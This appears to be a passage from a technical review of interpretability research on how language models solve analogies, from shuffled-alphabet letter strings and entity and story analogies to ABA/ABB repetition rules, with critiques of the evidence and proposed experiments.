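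An invariant representation could still drive a model's answers despite the split between heads. Opiełka and colleagues required each head to group all seven relations at once, so they would have missed a head that represents a single relation well. They also scored only attention heads, so they would have missed anything in the MLP layers. Lindsey and colleagues found antonym features in the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that were both shared across languages and used to produce the answer.

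## "Next" and "previous": why models fail on shuffled alphabets

Antonyms, plurals and translations depend on facts about particular words, but "next" can apply to any ordered list, including one a person has just seen for the first time. A model with such a general concept of "next" should be able to step through an unfamiliar order. Researchers test this with shuffled alphabets, and some models do much worse on these than on the normal alphabet. In a 2025 preprint, Opiełka and colleagues propose that these models have no reusable representation of "next" and rely on lists they memorised in training.

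### Letter-string analogies

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies as a small, controlled way to study how people make analogies. In a typical item, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the person has to decide what i j k l changes to. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet.

Now suppose that b and u swap places, so that the alphabet begins a u c d and ends r s t b v w x y z. If a u c d changes to a u c e, then q r s t should change to q r s b. Someone who ignored the new order would answer q r s u.

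In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 outscored the average student on most types of letter-string problem. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, then tested GPT-3 on shuffled alphabets and larger steps between letters, and it did substantially worse than people on nearly every type. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this more systematically. They used alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, seven of each kind, and also alphabets of non-letter symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet departed further from the normal order, and worst on symbols.

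The models could usually read the new order. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which letter came next, in cases where the shuffle had changed the answer or moved the letter, it was right every time. It named the previous letter correctly 97% of the time. So GPT-4 failed analogies even though it could name the next letters needed to solve them.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models fail because they are bad at counting, which a solver must do to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it reached roughly human accuracy. Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the task requires counting, because a solver can find what follows t by reading the letter to its right in the list.

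### How do current models do?

The best current models have nearly solved the basic items. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each of five models 1,200 problems in one shuffled alphabet. Half the problems used steps of one letter and half steps of two.

| Model | Accuracy, steps of one | Accuracy, steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
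| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in an earlier study scored 51.5% with steps of two, and only GLM-5.3 scored lower. Reasoning before the answer seems to help, since GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on steps of one at its lowest effort setting.

Many of the remaining errors come from problems that involve more than finding the next letter. In one type, the model must repair a sequence that contains a wrong letter. With steps of two, Kimi-K3 got 48% of these right and Qwen3.8-27B got 3%. We calculated from the overall scores that the two models averaged about 93% and 75%, respectively, on the other five types. Long and colleagues did not test the normal alphabet, so their study does not show how much accuracy each model loses through shuffling. They also used only one permutation.

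These tests measure behaviour, so they don't show how a model represents "next". The study of that question used Llama 3.1, an older model that answered without writing out any reasoning.

### The search for a shared "next"

Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts for "next" and "previous" in three presentations, each with five worked examples:

- **Items in familiar lists.** The lists were weekdays, months, letters and numbers, as in "Monday → Tuesday" for "next" and "eight → seven" for "previous".
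- **Abstract rows of letters.** In the row `. a c . * b . d`, the "previous" answer is c, the first letter to the left of the star, and the "next" answer is b.
- **Abstract rows of words.** These follow the same rule with words in place of letters.

They then looked for attention heads whose outputs grouped the prompts by concept, as they had done when building concept vectors for verbal relations. The best head for verbal relations had an RSA score of 0.75, but no head scored above 0.16 for "next" and "previous". The outputs instead grouped the prompts by list, or by whether the row contained letters or words. Llama 3.1 70B could still do the tasks, with 98% accuracy on familiar lists and 62% on the abstract rows.

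The prompts for the shuffled alphabets are adapted from Lewis and Mitchell, and each includes the alphabet and one worked example. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on "next" items.

| Letters moved | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the model handles each list separately. It can continue the weekdays because it has memorised them, but it has no general representation of "next" to apply to a new order. If they are right, the model fails on shuffled alphabets because it lacks that representation.

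### Does the missing representation explain the errors?

The accuracy figures fit this explanation less well than they first appear to. Llama 3.1 70B got only 35% right with the normal alphabet, where memory is enough, yet it was almost perfect on familiar lists. Something about the letter-string prompts must therefore cause most of those errors, whether or not the model has a general "next". Part of the cause may be that the prompts give only one worked example. In Wessel's test of ordinary letter strings, two much smaller models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, solved most of the "next" items when they saw two examples.

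The samples are also small. Opiełka and colleagues used 20 prompts per alphabet, so if the accuracies come from those prompts, 0.35 is seven correct answers and 0.10 is two. A fall from seven to zero is unlikely to be chance, but the scores for the shuffled alphabets differ from one another by only one or two correct answers. The score for symbols is three correct answers, and guessing would give two.

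If the model used one representation for all ordered lists, the similarity between letter-string prompts and familiar-list prompts should fall as more letters are moved. Opiełka and colleagues found no such trend. They take this as further evidence against a shared "next", but it also means that accuracy fell without a matching change in the similarities they measured.

The verbal relations raise a more basic problem, because the attention heads that affect the answer there are not the ones that represent the relation consistently. If a model can produce antonyms without using an invariant representation, lacking one for "next" does not by itself explain why it fails on shuffled alphabets.

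There is even less evidence on "previous", because Llama 3.1 70B got almost none of the "previous" letter strings right and Opiełka and colleagues left them out. They therefore could not check whether any activation distinguished "next" from "previous" in a shuffled alphabet. In the 2026 version, they tested only verbal relations, so the link between the missing representation and the errors remains a correlation in one model family.

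### Could RSA have missed it?

As in the four-prompt example, RSA can fall to zero while the activations still contain a usable direction. What we can conclude about "next" from a score of 0.16 therefore depends on what else varies between the prompts.

We calculated RSA scores for two hypothetical heads on six equal sets of prompts, "next" and "previous" in three presentations. We assumed that the presentation affects each head's output far more than the difference between "next" and "previous" does, and we ignored all other variation. A head that separates "next" from "previous" in an unrelated way in each presentation would score about 0.12, and one that separates them along the same direction in all three would score about 0.50. The best observed score is closer to 0.12. But real prompts also differ in their words and letters, and if the separation along the shared direction is small,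 that variation can lower the second head's score to 0.16 or below.

We have reason to expect a short direction, because *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* reports a bias towards easy features. In its experiments, the easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four inputs was odd. The easy feature's share of the activations kept growing long after the network had mastered it, while the network was learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between their shares but did not close it. Finding the star in a row and then the nearest letter on one side of it takes more steps than telling whether the row contains letters or words, which is easy to compute.

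Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but argue that the contrast with verbal relations still supports their conclusion. But the comparison is not quite fair, because a head can easily tell antonym prompts from category prompts by their different kinds of answer words. In the abstract rows, "next" and "previous" prompts use the same symbols and differ only in which answer goes with which row.

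RSA would also miss a general "next" that the model stores as an operation. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads, found in models of different sizes and architectures, that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and do the same for months and numbers. A successor head applies the same weights to every list, so it is a reusable "next" for familiar sequences. But its output represents "Tuesday" in one case and "April" in another, so a test of whether all "next" prompts produce similar outputs would give it a low score.

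### Circles and addition

The preprint also looked only for linear representations, and its authors mention the circular features found by Engels and colleagues as a reason for caution. A circle shows why a single "next" direction might not exist. Place the seven days at equal angles, so that day $k$ is at

$$c_k = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Because the days of the week lie on a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps add up to zero. No single vector can be added to every day to get the next one, but a rotation of about 51 degrees works for all seven. The circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, so Engels and colleagues still call the feature linear in one sense, though it is not one-dimensional.

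Researchers tested whether models use the circle by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the other day's. The models therefore use the circle to identify the starting day, but the experiment does not show that they find the answer by rotating around it.

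Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. At the last token, where the model combines the two inputs, they could not reliably find a circular representation until several layers after the sum appeared. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 help compute the sum for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

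Interventions support this account. When Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that represents the sum in "6+8=" and patched it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they patched from a month question into an addition prompt, the model gave the sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month.

The days also seem to be separate points rather than positions on a continuous dial. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but of no more than about 6 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted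 hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

The shared addition mechanism is the best evidence that Llama 3.1 has a reusable "next", since "next" means adding one. But this evidence comes from the 8B model and from questions that state the number of steps. Nobody has shown that the model uses the same mechanism when it has to infer "next" from examples such as "Monday → Tuesday".

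### Why else might a shuffled alphabet be hard?

If the model does step through lists by adding, a shuffled alphabet would cause trouble even if the model had a general "next". Llama has learned that August is month 8, but it has no stored number for a letter's place in an alphabet it has just been given. It would have to count, which is the difficulty that Webb, Holyoak and Lu proposed. Llama has a related problem with months. When Feucht and colleagues patched the model on month questions it had answered wrongly, they found that it had computed the right sum in 63% of interventions but then made an error in converting the sum to a month.

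Instead of counting, a model can look the letter up in the prompt. Transformers have a well-known mechanism for this, called an induction head. An earlier head records at each token which token came before it. The induction head then finds the token whose record matches the current token, and copies it. Given t, it finds the letter with t on its left, which is the next letter in the list.

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested such lookups on strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, including Llama 3.1 70B, were consistently better at retrieving the token to the right of a given one than the token to its left. In theory a transformer can learn both equally well, and the difference disappeared after fine-tuning on the unique lookups. Ordinary text seems to give models more practice at looking forwards, which could be why they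 did so badly on "previous" in the letter strings. Wessel saw the same asymmetry. With two examples, Gemma gave the correct changed letter in only 23.6% of "previous" items, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

Retrieval also became difficult in both directions when the given token appeared more than once. This normally happens in letter-string prompts, because a letter can appear in the alphabet, the worked example and the question. If the lookup fails, a model can still get the right answer from memory when the alphabet is in its usual order, but memory gives the wrong letter when the alphabet is shuffled.

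Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, found direct evidence that an old order persists beside a new one. They put the weekdays in a random circular order and gave Llama 3.1 8B long prompts made of pairs of neighbours from that order. With enough pairs, the model learned the new order well enough to name valid neighbours. The two directions in which the activations varied most still represented the normal week, and the new circle appeared in the third and fourth. A method that examines mainly the directions of greatest variation would have found only the old order. Either neighbour counted as correct, so the experiment shows that the model can represent a new order, but not that it can tell "next" from "previous" within it.

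### What experiment would decide the matter?

To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to change the representation of "next" and see what happens to the answers. The method that Feucht and colleagues used to patch between addition and months would suit this, because it can find a small subspace that carries one variable and test it on another task. The experiment could have four steps:

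1. Choose an open-weight model that handles "next" and "previous" well on familiar lists and gets some shuffled-alphabet items right. Write the prompts in pairs that differ only in the direction asked for.
2. Using weekdays and months, find a subspace whose contents switch the answer from the next item to the previous one when patched between prompts.
3. Patch the same subspace, without further training, between shuffled-alphabet prompts that the model answers correctly. In the alphabet that ends r s t b v w x y z, the answer for t should switch from b to s. If it does, the model uses a shared representation of direction. If the switch works only with a subspace trained on shuffled alphabets, the representations are probably separate.
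4. Take the items that the model gets wrong and patch in "next" from a familiar list. If accuracy rises, the model was failing to represent or use "next". If it does not rise, but patching in the letter's position does help, the model was failing to find its place in the list.

The test would need lists not used to find the subspace, and random subspaces for comparison, since a flexible search can find a subspace that works only on its own training prompts. It would also need several model families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared three models with about 1 billion active parameters that continue ordinary sequences similarly well (76–81% accuracy). In OLMo and OLMoE, the leading candidates for successor heads attend mostly to the current item, while the top candidate in Pythia attends mostly to the previous item (91% of its attention).

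## Analogies between entities and between stories

A letter-string analogy contains everything needed to solve it. To complete "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", a model must also know who wrote the two books. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied why models get such items wrong even when they know the facts. (This is a different group from the Lee, Canby and colleagues who surveyed the linear representation hypothesis.)

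Lee and colleagues distinguish two steps. The model first has to encode the relation, so that its activations represent "author of" after it reads the first pair. It then has to apply the relation to get from *1984* to George Orwell. People mostly struggle with the first step, and find it fairly easy to apply the relation to a new case once they have it. Lee and colleagues tested whether the same is true of three open-weight models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 14B.

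### Choosing the questions

The researchers combined pairs of entities that share a relation into about 50,000 analogies. They left out relations with several right answers, such as "interested in", and those whose answers change over time, such as "head of state". Then they removed two kinds of item for each model:

- **Missing facts.** The model had to complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is" correctly.
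- **Shortcuts.** If the model still answered "George Orwell" when the prompt left out Jane Austen, or when it contained only "1984 is to", it did not need the analogy.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues had used similar filters in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) for two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is".

After filtering, 1,733 to 2,600 analogies remained for each model, and the models solved 43% to 57% of them. The filters changed the mix of easy and hard items, so these percentages do not measure how well the models solve analogies in general. Lee and colleagues sampled 500 analogies that each model solved and 500 that it did not.

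The check for missing facts shows only that the model can find the author when the prompt names the relation. An analogy also requires the model to recognise the relation "author of" from a book and a name, which the check does not test.

### Which tokens does the answer depend on?

To find out where the answer comes from, Lee and colleagues used attention knockout, which stops one token from copying information from another. An attention head gives each earlier token $i$ a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights:

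$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weight $w_i$ determines how much the head copies from token $i$. Setting $s_i$ to $-\infty$ makes $w_i$ zero, so nothing passes directly from token $i$. Lee and colleagues blocked the final token's access to one part of the analogy at a time, in a moving window of a fifth of the layers (eight of 40 in Llama 2 13B).

Blocking the first entity (*Persuasion*) made little difference. Blocking the second (Jane Austen) or the third (*1984*) in the middle-to-upper layers lowered accuracy noticeably. The model may still use *Persuasion*, because the tokens of "Jane Austen" come later and may already contain the relevant information from it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which applied knockout to factual recall, notes that information can move between positions in this way before it reaches the blocked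 layers.

In the analogies that the models got wrong, blocking the word "as" also had a strong effect, mainly in the early-to-middle layers. Lee and colleagues suspected that "as" was receiving the wrong information or failing to pass information on. However, they scored correct answers by accuracy and wrong answers by whether the text changed at all, even to another wrong answer. If the models are less certain when they are wrong, their answers will change more easily whichever token is blocked.

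### Having a model describe its own activations

Knockout shows that a token matters, but not what information it carries. For that, Lee and colleagues used a method that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced for turning an activation into a description in words. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on the analogy and record the activation of one token, such as the end of "Jane Austen", at one layer.
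2. Run the model on a second prompt that contains a few sample descriptions and ends in a placeholder, "x". Replace the activation of "x" with the recorded one.
3. Let the model continue writing, and read the result as a description of the activation.

To test for information about an entity, the second prompt described Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung before the placeholder. Lee and colleagues compiled a list of related entities from 100 Wikipedia paragraphs and counted a description as a success if it mentioned any of them. To test for the relation, the prompt gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "Persuasion is to x", and the model had to name the correct relation.

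Information about the second and third entities persisted into the middle-to-upper layers whether or not the model solved the analogy. There was much less information about the relation when the model answered incorrectly. Lee and colleagues conclude that missing relational information is a key factor in these failures.

The prompts make it hard to tell whether the relation was in the activation. Lee and colleagues tested the third entity with the prompt "x is to George Orwell", which contains the answer. If the activation identifies the book as *1984*, the model can work out "author of" from its own knowledge. In one of their examples, the prompt included Miguel de Cervantes, and the model described the activation for *Don Quixote* as "author of Don Quixote". Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers after the patch can add information missing from the activation.

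This problem also occurs in practice. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on six kinds of facts, such as a country's currency or a star's constellation. Patchscopes produced the right answer 38% of the time on average, while the same model got 64% when it received the original text and the question but no activation. A correct description may therefore reflect what the describing model already knows.

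The difference between right and wrong answers is harder to dismiss, since the prompts gave the same help in both groups. But Lee and colleagues do not report matching the groups by relation, and some relations may be harder to name than others. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at the second entity, "Jane Austen", cannot depend on what comes after it, and any gap there must come from differences between the first pairs in the two groups. A simple check would be to give the model each first pair as ordinary text and ask for the relation. If it did equally badly on the pairs from the failed analogies, the Patchscopes result would reflect which relations are hard to name, rather than what the model lost while solving the analogy.

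### Repairing the wrong answers

The strongest evidence comes from two attempts to repair errors, because each attempt changes the model's input or activations and measures the effect on the answer.

In the first experiment, Lee and colleagues took analogies the model had got wrong and replaced only the first pair, using one from an analogy with the same relation that the model had got right. For example, "Persuasion is to Jane Austen" might become "Don Quixote is to Miguel de Cervantes". This corrected 32% to 38% of the errors.

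In the second experiment, they took the analogies that the models still got wrong and copied the activation of the second entity onto the word "as". They tried every combination of layers and reported the best one for each model. This corrected 26% to 38% of the remaining errors.

| Model | Repaired by the swap | Repaired by the copy, as a share of the rest | Repaired in total | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
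| Llama 2 13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% | 44.7% |

The second percentage applies only to the errors that the swap did not repair, so the two percentages cannot be added. Of 1,000 errors by Gemma 7B, the swap would repair 384. The copy would repair 38.1% of the remaining 616, or about 235, for a total of 619.

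The swap can separate a failure to encode the relation from a failure to apply it. Because the model reads from left to right, the new pair produces exactly the same activations as it did in the analogy that the model solved, so we know those activations can convey the relation. If the answer is now right, the model had probably failed to extract the relation from the original pair. If it is still wrong, the model has a usable relation but does not apply it to this third entity. The copy then tests one reason for that by moving what the model has at "Jane Austen" to the next word, without adding new information to the prompt. If this corrects the answer, the relation was probably available at "Jane Austen" but did not reach the next word.

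On this reading, about a third of the errors are failures to encode the relation, and most of the others involve applying it. That would differ from the human pattern and fit the finding from the study of word relations that a model can form a correct concept vector and still answer wrongly.

### How secure is the split?

Both experiments covered only three relations ("official language of", "author of" and "composer of"), and Lee and colleagues do not say how many errors they tested. The swap also needs a comparison, because if a model gives two answers similar probabilities, any change to the first pair might lead it to the right one. Swapping in pairs from other failed analogies would show how often this happens, and only repairs above that rate would be evidence about encoding. Many countries also share a language, so if the new pair is "Mexico is to Spanish" and the question is about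 Chile, the model can get the answer right by repeating a word. Lee and colleagues do not report excluding such cases.

The repair rate from copying is probably inflated, because the researchers chose the best combination of source and target layer on the same errors that they used to score it. Llama 2 13B has 40 layers, so they had 1,600 combinations to choose from. The effect is unlikely to be pure chance, since the successful combinations follow a pattern. Copying worked mainly from the early and middle layers of the second entity to the early layers of "as".

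More seriously, no evidence shows that copying the activation works by carrying over the relation. The appendix maps the results by layer for all three models but contains no control patches. If the model had originally completed "1984 is to" with "dystopia", copying in the activation for any person's name might push it towards naming a person, and George Orwell is the obvious one. To rule this out, one would copy the activation for a film director's or composer's name onto "as" and check that it corrects fewer answers than the activation for an author's name does.

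In a related experiment, Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, asked a model with 3 billion parameters two-step questions about weekdays and copied the last token's activation from a later layer to an earlier one. With the best pair of layers, accuracy was 36.7%, compared with 29.0% in a control where the activation came from a different question with a different answer. In a second run, another pair of layers had the larger advantage over its control. Serval concludes that effects of this size do not reliably show where a model computes the second step.

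Even a genuine repair can have more than one explanation. Biran and colleagues, who introduced this kind of copying as "back-patching", could repair 32% to 66% of errors on two-step questions, depending on the model and token. They counted an error as repairable if any pair of layers worked for it, which is more generous than choosing one pair for the whole set. They think the model finishes the first step too late, when the remaining layers lack the knowledge needed for the second. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) instead argues that the copy makes up for weak recall in the early layers.

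Either account could apply to analogies. When Lee and colleagues copied an activation from a middle layer to an early one, they gave the model extra layers in which to process it, which could repair an answer even if nothing had gone wrong at "as". The experiments show that many errors can be repaired without teaching the model new facts, but exactly how the errors divide between encoding and applying remains uncertain.

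### Matching whole stories

Unlike an analogy between entities, which depends on one relation, an analogy between stories depends on several at once. In one source story from *StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), acid in rainwater breaks down rock, in which plants grow. In the analogous story, salty ocean water erodes metal, on which corals thrive. The distractor, in which plant roots and acids break up rock, shares more nouns with the source, but its parts do not correspond to the source's.

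Lee and colleagues gave chat versions of similar models 360 of these questions, with only the analogous story and the distractor as options. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right, so random guessing would score 25%. Llama 2 13B scored 42%, Qwen2.5 14B 55% and Gemma 2 9B 61%. People got 85.7% right in the original version, which had four options.

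To see whether a model lines up the parts of two stories, Lee and colleagues defined a mutual alignment score. At a given layer, they compared the activation of every token in the source with that of every token in the other story. Two tokens match if each is the other's most similar token. For stories with $m$ and $n$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{MAS} = \frac{\text{number of mutual best matches}}{\min(m, n)}$$

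Take "virus invades cell" and "burglar enters house", with these invented cosine similarities:

| | burglar | enters | house |
|---|---|---|---|
| virus | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| invades | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| cell | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

"Virus" and "burglar" are each other's best match, and so are "invades" and "enters". The best match for "house" is "cell", but "cell" is closer to "burglar" than to "house", so that pair does not count and the score is 2/3.

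When the models answered correctly, the source aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, and the difference was greatest in the middle layers. When they answered wrongly, the source aligned better with the distractor in most layers, but still aligned slightly better with the analogous story in the middle layers.

Shared nouns cannot easily explain the result for correct answers, because the distractor has more of them, but similar sentence structure might. Cheng and colleagues had a language model write many of the analogous stories from the source stories, often with parallel wording. One pair uses nearly the same sentences to describe a man who receives the wrong key to an entrance and a woman who receives the wrong password to a website. The score counts all tokens, so matching sentence structure could raise it. The result for wrong answers could also reflect the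 questions themselves, since a distractor that closely resembles the source would have a higher score and be harder to reject. Lee and colleagues did not test whether changing the alignment changes the answer.

### Can a probe recognise an analogy?

Lee and colleagues also trained linear probes on individual attention heads to tell source-and-analogy pairs from source-and-distractor pairs. In layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5 14B, the probes averaged 82.9% accuracy on pairs outside their training set, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the model represents analogical structure separately from shared vocabulary.

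The labels do not support that conclusion. Cheng and colleagues chose distractors whose nouns resemble those of the source story, and analogous stories that have little in common with it on the surface. A probe could therefore do well by detecting similar nouns and calling those pairs distractors. This is the same problem of unbalanced prompts as in the four-prompt example, except that the confound is noun similarity rather than format. The dataset includes separate human ratings of entity similarity and relation similarity, so researchers could balance the pairs and repeat the test.

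*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) reported much weaker results with better-balanced stories. The study asked models to rank stories by whether they illustrate the same proverb as a given story. Some of the matching stories and some of the non-matching ones resembled the given story on the surface. The study scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 when all the matching stories come first. Probes on small Llama 3 models reached about 0.35, barely above the 0.32 from comparing activations by cosine similarity. These models are smaller than Qwen2.5 14B and the task is different, so the result does not refute the 82.9%, but it suggests that surface similarity could account for much of it.

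There is some independent support for the idea that models solve analogies by lining up two structures. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on two sets of invented entities with the same pattern of relations. The models had to learn which entity in one set plays the role of a given entity in the other. First the vectors for the two sets lined up, and then the models learned to map between them by adding a vector:

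$$e_t \approx e_s + f$$

Here $e_s$ is the vector for the starting entity, $e_t$ is the vector for its counterpart, and $f$ represents the mapping. This resembles the division between encoding and applying, although here the model encodes a whole structure. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the activations of corresponding entities also moved closer together as the correct answer became more probable. This happened in the later layers, whereas the alignment between stories peaked in the middle layers. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence is correlational.

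Newer models are far better at the task. McGovern and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, scored about 0.82 on the proverb stories when prompted, while Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters scored about 0.35. The weights of the two newer models are not public, so outside researchers cannot check whether these models succeed by aligning the stories more closely or in some other way.

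## Repetition rules such as ABA and ABB

In a repetition-rule task, a model sees a few triples of arbitrary tokens that follow one pattern, such as ABA (the third item repeats the first) or ABB (the third repeats the second), and has to complete a new triple. This requires no factual knowledge, unlike an analogy between books and authors, where a wrong answer can come from a missing or mistaken fact as well as from mishandling the relation. The task comes from psychology, where Marcus and colleagues used it in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

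In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) built the triples from random tokens such as "iac" and "ptest", so a model can't use what it has learned about these tokens to find the answer. Llama 3.1 70B got 95% right after two examples. The researchers propose that it does so in three stages, which together amount to a form of symbol processing.

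### One prompt, step by step

In this prompt, carets separate the items and each line holds one triple:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The rule is ABA, so the answer is "ks". How much an attention head copies from token $i$ depends on how well its query vector $q$ at the current token matches its key vector $k_i$ at token $i$. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score for the match is $q \cdot k_i$. What the head copies is a third vector, the value at token $i$. Each stage uses these vectors differently:

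1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, act at the third item of each example. Their queries and keys depend on the tokens, so the second "iac" matches the first. The value at the first "iac" contains only its position in the triple, so the output is "same as the first item", or A for short. The output for "ptest" is the same.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the last caret. They copy the variable from the third item of each example, which gives the prediction that an A comes next.
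3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, also act at the last caret. The predicted A serves as the query and matches the first item of the unfinished triple, and the head copies that item's token, "ks".

The third stage works only if the model has already marked "ks" as an A. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but assumed it based on earlier evidence that language models tag related items with a shared vector.

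### Evidence for each stage

The patching experiments use a second prompt, which contains the same tokens but follows ABB:

```
ilege ^ iac ^ iac
yi ^ ptest ^ ptest
ixe ^ ks ^
```

The answer is again "ks", and the third items are also the same. Yang and colleagues patched each head's output at the third items from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If a head represents tokens, the patch should change nothing. If it represents variables, the model should treat the examples as ABB and answer "ixe". Neither original prompt has "ixe" as its answer, so the patch cannot produce it by copying over an answer.

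The same patch at the last caret identifies symbolic induction heads. To find retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same rule but with "ks" and "ixe" swapped in the last triple, which changes the answer.

They scored each head by its effect on the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If $z$ is a logit before the patch and $z'$ the same logit after it, the score is

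$$s = \big(z'_{\text{ixe}} - z'_{\text{ks}}\big) - \big(z_{\text{ixe}} - z_{\text{ks}}\big)$$

The best heads at the three stages scored about 0.5, 1 and 1.2. A score of $s$ multiplies the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by $e^s$, so patching these heads individually multiplies the odds by about 1.6, 2.7 and 3.3. These effects are modest for a model that is right 95% of the time, so no single head implements the rule on its own. The three groups of heads appeared in the predicted order through the layers.

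Attention patterns and representational similarity analysis (RSA) also matched the predictions. Here the RSA score is the Pearson correlation between the observed similarities and those expected if the outputs represented variables or tokens.

| Type of head | Where its attention goes | RSA, variables | RSA, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | From the third item to the earlier item that matches it | 0.56 | 0.24 |
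| Symbolic induction | From the last caret to the third item of each example | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | From the last caret to the item that is the answer | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The abstraction heads' outputs still contain some information about the tokens. To check whether they also contain a token-independent variable, Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe on prompts with one set of tokens and tested it on prompts with entirely different ones. The probe identified the variable 98.6% of the time from the abstraction heads and 98.1% from the symbolic induction heads. The variable is therefore invariant to the choice of tokens. The prompts all had the same layout, so the experiment didn't test whether the variable is also invariant to format.

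A model's representation of a repetition rule may change when the task's format changes. The heads that scored highly as symbolic induction heads were mostly the ones that produce function vectors (the correlation between the two scores is 0.86), and function vectors for word relations changed sharply between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Ordinary induction heads, which continue sequences of literal tokens, were a different set, with a correlation of 0.11.

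Finally, the researchers removed heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the probability of the correct answer on 40 new prompts. The probability quickly fell to zero for all three types. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers, or random heads, brought it to zero only once almost all of the model's 5,120 heads were gone. The model evidently needs the high-scoring heads for the task. But the experiment tested only repetition rules, and removing heads that produce function vectors would probably damage many other in-context tasks too.

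### Other models and tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 more open-weight models. Given ten examples, every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 model they tested, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, was almost perfectly accurate and had significant heads of all three types. The four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly. They had very few significant abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

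This fits the idea that a model without abstraction heads cannot learn the rule, but GPT-2 is also older, smaller and trained on less data. It also raises a problem for the account, because the GPT-2 models did have significant symbolic induction heads, which are supposed to continue a pattern of variables that the abstraction heads supply. Perhaps the GPT-2 models compute the variables in many heads that are each too weak to detect, or in their MLP layers.

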